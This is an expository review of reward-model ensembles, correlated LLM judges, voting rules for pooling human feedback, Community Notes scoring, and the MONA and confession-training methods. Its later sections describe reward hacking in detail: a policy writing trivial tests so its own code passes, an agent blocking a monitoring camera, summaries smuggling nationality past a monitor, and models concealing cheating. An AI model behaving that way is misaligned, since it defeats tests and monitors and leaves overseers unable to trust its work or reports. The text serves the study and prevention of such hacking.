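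Different pretraining helped because models with the same pretraining tended to overrate the same answers. When one of the largest models chose the best of 64 summaries, it scored its choices 2.88 on average. Models that shared its pretraining scored them 2.63, and models with different pretraining scored them 2.35. Fine-tuning builds on what a model has already learned about text, so two models that start from the same pretraining are likely to make some of the same mistakes. A new pretraining seed changed both the initial parameters and the sample of text the model learned from.

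The larger reward model was trained on the same labels as the ensembles, so Eisenstein and colleagues also used Google's PaLM 2, which was not trained on those labels, as a judge. Its judgements also favoured ensembles over single models, but they showed more reward hacking after reinforcement learning.

### Errors that every member shares

Some faults appeared whichever reward model or ensemble Eisenstein and colleagues used. After training for helpfulness on an ensemble whose members had different pretraining, about half of the policy's answers contained lists, compared with about 8% of the answers in the human-labelled data. Summaries of Reddit posts became twice as long and copied longer passages from the original. When the reward measured factual accuracy, summaries of news articles became shorter and left out numbers, which avoids numerical errors but tells the reader less.

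The human labels slightly favoured copying, and the policy greatly amplified this preference. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles capture uncertainty in close decisions but underestimate it for answers unlike any in the training data. On such answers, all the members can make the same mistake when they extrapolate a pattern from the data, so their scores still agree.

Those reward models shared an architecture and a set of labels. Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, tested an ensemble with more varied members. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on school mathematics problems without giving it the correct answers. After each solution, they asked an evaluator model "Is the answer correct?" and used the logarithm of the probability it gave to "Yes" as the reward.

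When the policy acted as its own evaluator, accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, close to the result of training on the correct answers. When training continued for much longer, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising, and the solutions became full of stock phrases such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer".

Rentschler and Roberts then averaged the rewards from four evaluators: the policy itself and fixed versions of Llama 3.2, SmolLM3 and Mistral Nemo. The reward rose more smoothly, but accuracy still collapsed late in training. The policy had learned patterns of wrong reasoning that most of the evaluators rated highly.

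Rentschler and Roberts's averaging rule was already fairly strict. Averaging logarithms ranks solutions as a product would, so one confident rejection lowers the reward sharply. If three evaluators gave "Yes" a probability of 0.99 and the fourth gave 0.01, the reward would be −1.16, worse than the −0.51 for a solution that all four rated 0.6. The winning solutions therefore probably drew few confident rejections. Rentschler and Roberts did not test using the lowest score as the reward, which might have taken longer to exploit if one evaluator scored the stock phrases poorly. All four evaluators were also fairly small models.

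### Making judges' errors less alike

Larger models from different companies can still make many of the same mistakes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), nine models from seven families judged how pairs of sentences were logically related, with the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer. The nine were equivalent to only about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors had been independent. The best single judge did about as well as the panel or better, and more sophisticated ways of weighting the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and nine independent judges.

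Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found even stronger correlation among newer models. Their judges chose the better of two answers in 400 pairs from RewardBench, a standard test for reward models:

| Judges | Average accuracy | Error correlation | Effective number | Majority-vote accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 small open-weight models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
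| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| Those 3 and 3 Gemini models | 89% | 0.44 | 1.9 | 90.0% |
| All 11 | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

The three models in the second row come from different companies, yet they made the same errors 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. Using different prompts and training seeds did not remove the shared errors either.

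Adding the small models to the six large ones doubled the effective number of judges and slightly improved the majority vote. But the three most accurate models did better without the others. The effective number measures how much errors overlap, not how common they are, so a group can have a higher effective number and still be less accurate. On 300 pairs about safety, where the large models had a much smaller advantage, the mixed group had the highest accuracy, 71.3%.

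Choosing judges from different model families can still help on some tasks. *SynthAVE* (2026), a paper on labelling products for online shops, measured an error correlation of 0.53 between judges from the same family and 0.34 between judges from different families. Its 21 judge configurations were equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes, but the panel outperformed every individual judge.

These studies tested judges on fixed sets of examples. During training, a policy would move towards answers that the judges wrongly approve together, so the same panel would probably offer less protection than one would expect from its effective number.

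Diversity also costs money, since each reward model needs its own training and computing power. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes cheaper designs, including several small output layers on one shared model and a single model made by averaging the parameters of several. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) found that a reward model with three output layers reduced overoptimisation compared with an ordinary one. But the output layers share the same pretraining, and Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembles with shared pretraining were less diverse.

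### Where ensembles still help

The best argument for ensembles is that they reduce errors specific to one reward model, which often improves the policy even when shared errors remain. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) supports this with a proof that if a reward is close enough to the true one on the starting model's answers, the gains from training on it carry over to the true reward. It also calculates how quickly averaging more reward models closes the gap.

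Afrin and Shihab found a modest benefit from using an ensemble. A very small model, which was right only 3% of the time, wrote 32 answers to each of 120 mathematics problems, and five judges were used to choose among them. At least one answer was correct for 44 of the problems. The mean of the five judges' scores picked a correct answer for 12 problems, and the best single judge did so for 9. The best rules for combining the scores managed 13, so rules more complicated than the mean had no clear advantage. The ensemble did more to stop scores from overstating quality than to improve the choice of answers.

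An ensemble can also flag rewards that may be unreliable without supplying the reward itself. *GARDO* (2025), a method for training image generators, uses several reward models to estimate uncertainty but trains the policy on only one of them.

However, Afrin and Shihab prove that no formula can detect a fully shared error from the scores alone. Suppose all five reward models give an answer a score of 2. Its true quality might be 2, or it might be −1 with every model scoring it 3 points too high. The scores are identical, so telling the two cases apart requires information from outside the ensemble.

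Rentschler and Roberts again used the policy as its own evaluator, but included the correct answer in the evaluator's prompt for a small share of the problems. Accuracy stayed stable when they did this for 10% of the problems and fell only slightly when they did it for 1%.

The logarithm in the reward may explain why 1% was enough. A more persuasive answer that raises the evaluator's probability of "Yes" from 0.90 to 0.99 adds only about 0.1 to the reward. If the evaluator can detect that the answer is wrong and lowers the probability to 0.0001, the reward is −9.2. Rentschler and Roberts used a version of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so these rare penalties keep their full size. They did not combine the known answers with the four-model ensemble, so the experiment doesn't show whether the extra evaluators would still have helped.

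## When the judges are people who disagree

Unlike the models in an ensemble, people can disagree about an answer without any of them being wrong, because they want different things from it. A developer who pools their labels to train one reward model applies a voting rule to these disagreements, and may not know it. Some researchers have proposed training the system to do better for whichever group it serves worst. Others have proposed rewarding text that is approved by people who usually disagree. The social network X already uses this test to decide which fact-checking notes to show.

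### How pooled labels become a vote

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) studies labels that depend on "hidden context", meaning anything that affects a person's choice but isn't in the reward model's input, such as the labeller's identity. It proves that a standard reward model trained on such labels ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that gives an answer points according to how highly each voter ranks it.

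Suppose a question has three possible answers. A majority of labellers ranks them A, B, C, and a minority ranks them B, C, A. Each person gives 2 points to their first choice, 1 to their second and 0 to their third.

| Answer | Points from each majority member | Points from each minority member | Average, 60/40 split | Average, 70/30 split | Points from the less satisfied group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
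| A | 2 | 0 | 1.2 | **1.4** | 0 |
| B | 1 | 2 | **1.4** | 1.3 | **1** |
| C | 0 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0 |

With a 60/40 split, the pooled count picks B, although 60% of people prefer A to B. It switches to A when the majority passes two-thirds, so with a 70/30 split it picks A. The last column shows the rule that maximises the worst-off group's points. This rule picks B both times because it doesn't depend on the size of the groups.

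A reward model produces the same ranking as the pooled count because both rank answers by their total wins. In the pooled count, each voter gives an answer one point for every rival they rank below it, so its average points equal the sum of its win rates against each rival. Training adjusts the reward model's scores until each answer's predicted wins, added up over all its rivals, match its actual wins. The answer with the most wins therefore gets the highest score, even if it loses to another answer head to head. With the 60/40 split, the fitted model would predict that 58% of people prefer B to A, although 60% prefer A.

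The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons, pairs chosen uniformly at random, a penalty on large scores, and a reward model flexible enough to give any answer any score. Real training only approximates these conditions. If the developer had shown labellers only A and B, A would have won 60/40. The choice of answers to compare can therefore change the result without anyone changing their mind. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) points to another difference from elections. An election has a fixed list of candidates, whereas a language model can produce a vast range of answers and changes as developers collect more data.

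Pooling does little harm when the disagreement is just noise, because if hidden context adds the same kind of random error to every answer, the reward model still ranks answers by their average benefit to people. Pooling can fail when some people have much more at stake than others. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose users are mostly well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American grant for low-income students. If mentioning it is worth −1 point to each of the 80% who don't need it and +10 points to each of the other 20%, the average benefit is +1.2 points, but 80% of the comparisons go against mentioning it. A comparison doesn't record how much someone cares, and Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average benefit from comparisons alone.

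People can also gain by misreporting their preferences under a Borda count. With the 60/40 split, if just over a third of the majority claimed to prefer C to B, B's average would drop below 1.2 and A would win.

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested pooling on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, where the hidden context is whether the labeller was judging helpfulness or harmlessness. They used jailbreak prompts, which are designed to get round a model's safety training, and paired a safe response with a harmful one for each. A reward model trained on the pooled data scored the harmful response higher 25.1% of the time, compared with 3.7% for one trained on the harmlessness data alone.

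They then trained reward models that give each answer a range of possible scores, and used a score near the bottom of the range. The better version scored the harmful response higher 13.4% of the time, and its accuracy on helpfulness was 66.2%, compared with 68.2% for the ordinary pooled model. This method doesn't require information about who gave each label or which criterion they used. But it penalises any answer that people disagree about, including one that a minority badly needs.

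### Training for the worst-served group

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, instead separated the labellers into groups. Their method needs to know which labels came from the same person, but not which group that person belongs to. The developer chooses the number of groups and starts with one reward model for each. The algorithm then repeats two steps:

1. It assigns each person to the reward model that best predicts their choices.
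2. It retrains each reward model on the labels of the people assigned to it.

Policy training begins once the groups have settled. At each step, the algorithm calculates the average reward the policy earns from each group's model, finds the lowest, and uses PPO to raise it, with the usual KL penalty. This is the AND rule applied to averages, with groups of people as the judges.

Because the rule applies to averages, a policy can do better than always giving answer B. If it gives A a third of the time and B the rest, both groups average 1.33 points. *MPO* (2025), a paper on combining preferences, shows that the max-min rule generalises the weighted sum. In effect, an opponent chooses the weights that make the best achievable total as low as possible. In the example, those weights are two-thirds for the majority and one-third for the minority, which give A and B equal totals.

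Chakraborty and colleagues justify the method with what they call an impossibility result. A reward model trained on pooled labels learns a weighted average of the groups' preferences, so it fits a small group worst. Suppose 90% of a majority and 20% of a minority prefer one answer to another, and the majority supplies 80% of the labels. The pooled preference is then 76%, which is 14 points from the majority's and 56 from the minority's. The theorem extends this error to the policy by setting a minimum on how much worse a group does under a policy trained on the pooled reward than under one trained for that group alone. This minimum is higher for smaller groups and for groups with more unusual preferences.

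The proof assumes that rewards are a linear function of an answer's features and that one group is clearly the most distinct. The result doesn't show that max-min training closes the gap. If two groups want opposite things, no single policy can be best for both, however many reward models the developer trains.

The first experiment in the MaxMin-RLHF paper simulated two groups with compatible preferences. A majority (80%) preferred positive film reviews, and a minority (20%) preferred short ones. GPT-2 wrote positive but long reviews when trained on one pooled reward model, and reviews that were both positive and short when trained with MaxMin-RLHF.

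The larger experiment used Tulu2-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, with GPT-4 simulating the labellers. When one group outnumbered the other ten to one, a single reward model predicted the larger group's choices 71.6% of the time and the smaller group's 42.0% of the time, which is worse than guessing. When the groups were equal in size, it predicted their choices 66.8% and 70.4% of the time, respectively. Using labels from 60 simulated users, half from each group, the max-min method assigned every user to the correct group after four rounds.

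Chakraborty and colleagues then trained policies for three different pairs of groups. The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred each policy's answers to the original model's, judging by the larger group's preferences and then by the smaller group's.

| Training | Pair 1 | Pair 2 | Pair 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reward model, labels 10:1 | 55.1% / 45.1% | 54.0% / 46.0% | 56.0% / 45.0% |
| One reward model, labels 1:1 | 56.0% / 52.0% | 53.7% / 54.0% | 55.9% / 52.6% |
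| MaxMin-RLHF | 57.5% / 60.0% | 54.5% / 56.0% | 57.8% / 55.6% |

MaxMin-RLHF did better for the smaller group without hurting the larger one. Its reward models learned from equal numbers of users, so the fairest comparison is with the middle row, where it leads by 0.8 to 8 percentage points. The test used only 50 prompts, which gives each figure a standard error of about 7 points. All six comparisons point in the same direction, which is better evidence than any one of them alone.

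### Can a small group hold out for what it wants?

One objection to the max-min rule is that it can give a tiny or extreme group a veto. If the points in the example are satisfaction scores, we can add a third group, with 1% of the population, that gives 2 points to a fourth answer, D, and nothing to the others. Everyone else gives D nothing. The max-min policy now returns D 40% of the time, and all three groups average 0.8 points. To satisfy 1% of people, the policy has lowered the average for the other 99% from 1.33.

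A group doesn't need extreme views to have this effect. If its reward model scores everything lower than the others do, the group will look badly served and most of the training will go toward satisfying it. People who expect the rule to protect them also have a reason to exaggerate their dissatisfaction. Siththaranjan and colleagues similarly say that counting how strongly people feel would help the students who need grants but could be "quite dangerous" if it meant catering to the most extreme preferences.

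Supporters of the rule can reply that pooling also lets one group, usually the largest, dictate the outcome. In the three-answer example, the minority gets B most of the time, and B is the majority's second choice, so the result is a compromise. The extreme group gets the outcome it wants only because it rejects every compromise.

The developer's choice of groups also limits the veto. If the algorithm may form only two groups, it will put the 1% in whichever larger group fits their labels better, and they will lose most of their influence. But the low-income students could lose their influence in the same way. Choosing the number of groups therefore means deciding whose objections count, which the max-min formula does not specify.

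### Community Notes: approval across viewpoints

X's Community Notes program uses a different test of agreement. Volunteers write short notes that add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate each note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). Li, De and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, give the core of the published scoring model:

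predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

Here μ is the general tendency to rate notes as helpful, and i_u is how generous this rater is compared with others. f_u is the rater's viewpoint, and f_n is how much the note appeals to one viewpoint over another. i_n is the note's helpfulness score.

The algorithm learns all these numbers from the ratings, so raters don't have to state their politics. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Li and Bakker, 2026) reports that negative viewpoint values correspond in practice to left-leaning raters and positive ones to right-leaning raters. The basic rule is to publish a note if i_n is above 0.4 and f_n is between −0.5 and 0.5 (*Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, 2025).

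Suppose 80% of a note's raters have a viewpoint of −1 and 20% have a viewpoint of +1, and that μ and i_u add up to 0.3 for everyone. Leaving out the small penalty that pulls the estimates towards zero, the model scores two invented notes as follows:

| Note | Average rating from the left | Average rating from the right | Average of all ratings | f_n | i_n |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partisan | 1.0 | 0.2 | **0.84** | −0.40 | 0.30 |
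| Broadly liked | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.80 | 0 | **0.50** |

The partisan note has the higher average rating because most of its raters are on the left. The model attributes much of that approval to shared viewpoint, so only the other note passes.

This rule is less strict than an AND rule because one side's enthusiasm can make up for some reluctance on the other. A note rated 1.0 by the left and 0.6 by the right would also have an i_n of 0.50. Strong opposition from one side can still block a note. Columbia Journalism Review's *As tech companies further embrace Community Notes* describes a note that lost its "helpful" status about a day after a Telegram channel asked its more than 160,000 subscribers to vote it down. The timing doesn't prove the campaign caused the change, but the reporters found at least 20 similar appeals by that channel and another.

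### Training AI writers on the ratings

Li and colleagues, several of whom work on Community Notes at X, proposed using this score to train language models that write notes. A reward model would predict how different types of people would rate a draft. The system would calculate the i_n those ratings would produce and use it as the reward. They call this reinforcement learning from community feedback. Real people would still rate the finished notes, which would help catch the reward model's mistakes.

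They also foresaw two problems. A writer trained to win ratings might learn to make false notes persuasive, with neutral language and a convincing set of sources. It might also settle into a bland, "optimally inoffensive" style. In the example above, a blunt note rated 0.9 by one side and 0.5 by the other would have an i_n of 0.40, just too low for publication. Leaving out a fact the second side dislikes might bring both ratings to 0.75 and raise i_n to 0.45, so the weaker note would be published. To counter this, Li and colleagues suggest also rewarding notes for novelty, though this would add a judge and so another trade-off.

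X opened Community Notes to AI writers in September 2025. Li and Bakker's system published 1,614 notes in the three months from November. Li and Bakker compared these with 1,332 human notes on the same set of posts. The system used existing models with written instructions and was not trained on ratings, but it filtered its drafts with a classifier that X had trained on ratings.

On the 0-to-1 rating scale, neutral raters scored the AI notes 0.098 higher than the human ones, left-leaning raters 0.095 higher, and right-leaning raters only 0.012 higher. A smaller share of the AI notes reached "helpful" status (13% against 18%), but the AI notes usually appeared later and so collected fewer ratings. When Li and Bakker recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes averaged 0.21 and the human notes 0.18.

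Raters also gave reasons for their ratings. They were less likely to call the AI notes argumentative or biased than human notes (15.4% against 22.3%) and more likely to praise their sources. They called the AI notes incorrect about as often as human notes (24.0% against 22.6%, a difference that could be chance). The advantage therefore seems to come more from tone and sourcing than from fewer perceived errors. Raters were also more likely to say that the AI notes weren't needed, often because the system had corrected a joke or an opinion.

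*Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) describes the Community Writer, built by the Community Notes team at SpaceXAI. One of its two writing models is a version of Grok that the team trained on data about which notes people had found helpful. The paper doesn't give the reward formula, so it isn't clear how closely the training follows the 2025 proposal. In June 2026, the Community Writer produced 41% of proposed notes and 52% of the notes rated helpful, while using 22% of the raters' effort.

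Those figures describe the whole system, much of which is filters. One model predicts which posts are likely to get a helpful note. It discards 83% of posts on the largest feed, including about a quarter of the posts there that had a successful human-written note. Other models reject weak drafts, and another deletes notes with poor early ratings. X also lets writers with better results submit more notes. A writer with a net success rate of 10% may submit 50 a day, and one with 20% may submit 500. All of this saves raters' time, but it also rewards avoiding posts on which agreement is unlikely. Miller and colleagues don't compare the trained writing model with the untrained one, so the effect of the training is unknown. They measured ratings, speed and coverage, but not whether the notes were accurate or had become blander.

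AI writers could also narrow which subjects get notes. R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* counted 27 enrolled AI accounts in data up to March 2026. Indicator's *8 AI bots now write 50% of X's Community Notes* (2026) argues that the languages and topics the bots cover reflect how a few operators set them up. Humans still provide some variety. In Miller and colleagues' data, 30% of posts with a helpful note had no AI proposal.

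### What voting theory rules out

Economists have known since the 1950s that every rule for combining rankings has drawbacks. Arrow's impossibility theorem, which *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) applies to AI training, concerns rules that turn people's rankings of three or more options into one collective ranking. It asks for a rule that

- works for any set of individual rankings and always gives a complete, consistent result,
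- ranks one option above another if everyone does,
- ranks two options using only people's preferences between those two, and
- doesn't simply copy one person's ranking.

No rule can meet all of these requirements. The Borda count fails the third. With the 60/40 split, it ranks B above A when C is an option and A above B when C is not. A similar theorem covers rules that only pick a winner.

Arrow's theorem assumes that people supply only rankings. The max-min rule avoids the theorem by comparing scores between groups, which assumes that a point is worth the same in every group. Comparison labels provide no evidence for this assumption. Community Notes also uses more than rankings. A note's score depends partly on how its raters judged other notes, because those ratings are used to estimate the raters' viewpoints.

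*Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) studies a narrower setting, in which each answer is a list of measurable features and each person scores it by adding up the features with their own weights. The collective reward must also be a weighted sum of the features. Standard reward-model training can then misrank two answers even when everyone prefers the same one, because the reward has few adjustable weights and getting that pair wrong may let it fit the others better. This can't happen with the fully flexible reward model in the Borda theorem, because an answer that everyone prefers to another also has the higher Borda count.

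The paper proposes a rule that avoids the problem. A later method, from *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026), is designed to be practical to run. It produces fewer such violations than standard training but doesn't eliminate them. It also produces fewer results that contradict a consistent set of majority preferences, as the Borda count does when it ranks B above A with the 60/40 split.

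Respecting majorities also has a drawback for minorities. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) discusses Nash learning from human feedback and its link to a voting rule called maximal lotteries. Nash learning trains a policy to win at least half the time in head-to-head comparisons with any other policy. If one answer beats every other by a majority, maximal lotteries always chooses it. With the 60/40 split, it would always choose A, the minority's last choice.

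## MONA and confessions: keeping two judgements apart

Voting rules for people and formulas for reward models both merge several verdicts into one reward. Two recent methods instead limit what each verdict can reinforce. Google DeepMind's MONA stops the reward for a later step from reinforcing an earlier one. OpenAI's confession training has a model report on its own answer, and rewards the report separately from the answer.

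### How a late reward reaches an early step

A system that works in several steps may get a reward after each one. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains each action on its own reward plus the rewards that follow, so a high reward at the end reinforces the earlier steps that led to it. This teaches the system to plan ahead, but can also teach it to use early steps to make a later judge easier to satisfy, even if the person overseeing it would object to those steps.

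Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, call this multi-step reward hacking. By their definition, the high reward must depend on at least two steps, neither of which would have been enough alone. Each step can look harmless, so judging them one at a time may miss the problem. Their method, myopic optimization with non-myopic approval (MONA), replaces the later rewards with a forecast:

| | Ordinary reinforcement learning | MONA |
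|---|---|---|
| Reward for taking action a in state s | r(s, a) | r(s, a) |
| Added for the future | expected value of γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … | A(s, a) |
| Where the addition comes from | rewards the policy goes on to earn | the overseer's forecast |

Here r₁ and r₂ are the rewards one and two steps later, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that can make later rewards count for less. A(s, a) is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the policy's prospects. The overseer can be a person, a reward model or a hand-written rule. Farquhar and colleagues say Christiano's proposal for approval-directed agents has a similar aim.

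Within a single step, MONA still adds two scores together, so it has the usual problems of a sum. But rewards from later steps no longer affect how training treats an action. Farquhar and colleagues prove that this removes the policy's incentive to influence later states and rewards. The policy can still gain by making its current action look better to the overseer than it is, so MONA doesn't prevent single-step hacks such as flattery.

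### Tests that make the code easy

In the first experiment, Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small Google model, wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote a program to pass them. A fixed copy of the same model judged whether each test was valid and correct, but not whether the tests covered the whole problem. The program's reward was the share of those tests it passed, minus a small penalty for length, so the model's own tests set the standard for its program.

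Suppose the policy can write either ten varied tests or one easy test ten times. If all the tests are correct, both sets earn 0.2, the most the first step can pay. Suppose also that the program then passes 70% of the varied tests or all of the easy ones. Leaving out the length penalty and setting γ to 1, the two methods train the first step on these totals:

| Tests | Reward for tests | Later reward for program | Ordinary training | MONA |
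|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten varied tests | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| One easy test, ten times | 0.2 | 1.0 | **1.2** | 0.2 |

Ordinary training reinforces the easy tests more strongly than the harder ones, even though the judge of the tests gave both sets the same rating. MONA reinforces both sets equally. Both methods reward the program for passing whatever tests the policy wrote, but MONA puts no extra pressure on the policy to make those tests easy.

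Farquhar and colleagues trained the model ten times with each method, using the same rewards. Both methods improved its programs for the first 300 to 400 training steps, but ordinary training was already producing narrower tests, and by about step 500 the tests were trivial. For a problem that asked for a sorted list, the ordinarily trained policy wrote the same test ten times, using a list that was already in order, and a program that returned its input unchanged. Leaving out the sorting command also made the program eight characters shorter, which reduced the length penalty by 0.016. The policy trained with MONA wrote a program that sorted the list.

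Later in ordinary training, the policy settled on repeating one test and writing a program that always returned the same value. It earned more reward than the MONA policy but did worse on high-quality tests it had not written.

The experiment was somewhat artificial. Gemini could already solve most of these problems, so the researchers told it to act as a bad programmer, which left room for training to improve it. They think this instruction may have subtly affected what it learned.

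MONA's reward for the tests also gave no credit for how well they covered the problem. The policy probably kept writing varied tests because the original model did so and nothing pushed it strongly towards easy ones. An easy test is the safest way to satisfy a judge of correctness, so the range of tests might still have narrowed with much longer training. MONA also does not stop the policy from writing a program that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected outputs, because that takes only one step.

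### Blocking the camera

Farquhar and colleagues studied longer tasks in a simple grid world. An agent on a 4×4 grid has up to 50 moves to push a box into a hole. A camera monitors the hole, and the task ends when it detects a box going in. Each box earns 1 point, and each move subtracts 0.01. The designers want only one box in the hole, but the agent can block the camera with one box and then push both boxes in. An intended solution that took 5 moves would earn 0.95 points, while a hack that took 15 would earn 1.85.

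Under MONA, the second box's reward cannot reinforce the move that blocks the camera. The researchers calculated the forecast from a policy that pushes in only one box, so it favoured moves that helped with the intended task. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, gives the final rates from PPO training, using data that DeepMind released, and adds a result of his own:

| Training | Intended behaviour | Reward hacking |
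|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 7.7% | 91.5% |
| MONA, calculated forecast | 99.9% | 0.0% |
| MONA, learned forecast (Heath) | 11.9% | 0.0% |

To test whether MONA had succeeded only because the policy never tried blocking the camera, Farquhar and colleagues started MONA from a policy that always did. MONA removed the behaviour and taught the intended one in about as many steps as it took to train a policy from scratch.

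Farquhar and colleagues also tried methods between MONA and ordinary training, in which each action counts the rewards from a limited number of later steps. Looking further ahead generally helped the agent complete the task but made hacking more common. With a noisier forecast, the agent had to look further ahead to do well, though even with a lot of noise some settings gave good performance without hacking. Looking further ahead can also make the agent do worse. In a small example they constructed, an agent that looks one step ahead earns 91 points, while one that looks two steps ahead takes another path and loses 91.

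The calculated forecast requires an overseer that already knows how to do the task. Heath, an independent researcher, instead trained two classifiers, one to estimate the chance of intended behaviour and one to estimate the chance of hacking, and used the first estimate minus the second as the forecast. His best version never hacked, but it rarely completed the task.

That result is weak evidence about whether a learned forecast is safe. Heath trained this version for 1,536 steps, against about a million in the original experiment, and he attributes the low success rate to insufficient training. A policy that can barely push one box into the hole has had little chance to learn the longer sequence needed to block the camera. His first two rows come from the original data, so they are not an independent replication.

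### Why a forecast must not use the outcome

If a forecast is based on what happens, the hack can return. Farquhar and colleagues tested this with invented loan applications. The model summarised an application, then accepted or rejected it from the summary alone. A monitor penalised any reference to nationality in the summary. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the rewarded decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time.

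A correct decision earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 1, so a policy that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. The policy from ordinary training scored higher, although the monitor found almost nothing to penalise. When the researchers changed only the nationality on an application, the policy's decision often changed. With MONA, the score stayed at about 0.4 and changing the nationality had little effect.

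In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's score, so it rewarded references to nationality, but ordinary training still gave much the same result. The monitor therefore had little influence on what the policy learned, and MONA's advantage came from keeping the reward for the decision away from the summary.

They then replaced the overseer's forecast for each summary with the score a fixed model earned by making a decision from that summary. The policy being trained still made its own decisions, but its summaries now earned more if they steered the fixed model towards the rewarded decision. The hack returned. In the extreme case, the overseer waits for the policy's final reward and passes it back to each step, which is ordinary reinforcement learning.

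A more accurate forecast of the policy's final reward can therefore encourage a hack. If the overseer asked traders to bet on that reward, they might notice that a summary contained hidden information and correctly predict a high reward. The forecast has to estimate instead whether a step is useful for the reasons the overseer has in mind.

### The cost of limited foresight

MONA can't teach a good strategy if the overseer doesn't see why its early steps are useful. In a 2016 game against the champion Lee Sedol, DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played a move, known as Move 37, that experts at first took for a mistake but that turned out to be brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues think such a move would be difficult or impossible to learn with MONA, because an overseer would have predicted that it was unlikely to help.

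In Go, a surprising strategy that wins is a good one, because winning is exactly what the designers want. When the reward is imperfect, a surprising strategy can score well without being good. Suppose an overseer forecasts 0.5 for a familiar strategy and 0.2 for a strange one, but the strange one earns a reward of 0.9. If that reward is accurate, MONA loses 0.4 by choosing the familiar strategy. If the strange strategy has deceived the judge and is really worth −1, MONA avoids a loss of 1.5. With these numbers, ordinary training does better on average only if more than about 79% of such strategies are really worth 0.9.

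A policy trained with MONA can do things its overseer couldn't, because judging a step is often easier than thinking of it. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the forecast is of how well an expert would do after each action, the policy will earn at least as much reward as the expert. They also prove that with a perfect forecast of the best possible play, MONA would find the best policy. Both proofs assume perfect training and define success as reward, so they don't show that the behaviour is what the designers want.

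In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of the time and recommended better monitoring for reward hacking first. They designed MONA for systems whose plans people can no longer evaluate, or for cases where even rare, disguised failures would be unacceptable. MONA requires the developer to choose steps small enough to judge, because a single-step hack can do as much damage as a multi-step one if the step contains an entire project.

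### A report with its own reward

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way to separate rewards by output, whereas MONA separates them by time. OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to answer a request as usual and then, if prompted by a system message, to write a "confession". The confession lists the instructions and goals the answer should have met, whether it met each one, and any uncertainties or difficult judgements.

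The usual judges score the answer for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. A separate reward model scores the report for completeness and accuracy. The report's score never changes the answer's reward, so if the model cheated and the judges missed it, the model can admit this in the report, keep the reward for the answer and also earn the reward for the report.

Suppose the model has cheated on a task and the judge of its answer gives the answer 1 point. An honest report also earns 1 point, and the judge of the report accepts a false denial half the time. The table compares OpenAI's method with a scheme that rewards the answer and the report with a single combined score, and takes away the answer's point if the report admits cheating.

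| Report | Reward for the report, kept separate | One total |
|---|---|---|
| Admits cheating | **1.0** | 0 + 1.0 = 1.0 |
| Denies cheating | 0.5 | 1.0 + 0.5 = **1.5** |

With a single total, the model gets more reward by hiding the fault. In this example, the weight on honesty would have to be above 2 to change that. If the rewards are kept separate, the model gets more reward by admitting the fault at any positive weight.

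Adding the two rewards together could encourage cheating even if the answer's judge never saw the report. For example, a serious attempt at a hard problem might earn 0.6 on average, but its report only 0.7 because the model can't tell whether it succeeded. A blatant cheat might earn 0.5, and its report 0.95 because the cheating is easy to describe. The totals are 1.30 for the attempt and 1.45 for the cheat, so training would favour the cheat. Separate rewards avoid this too, since a good report can't raise the answer's reward.

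### How often the model admitted its faults

OpenAI tested the model on tasks designed to provoke behaviour such as hacking, inventing facts and breaking instructions. On average, the model failed to comply and did not admit it in 4.4% of all cases. The share of failures it admitted depends on how often it failed. That share would be about 91% if the model failed in half of all cases, and 78% if it failed in a fifth.

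According to OpenAI, almost all of the missed admissions came from genuine confusion, either because the instructions were ambiguous or because the model didn't realise it had made a mistake. An honesty reward can't do much about these cases, because a model can honestly report only what it recognises.

*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares a model's reports from before and after a newer, improved version of the training. The model's reports were mostly right even before training when it had behaved well. Training made it much more likely, after behaving badly, to name the goal it had failed to meet instead of saying it was unsure.

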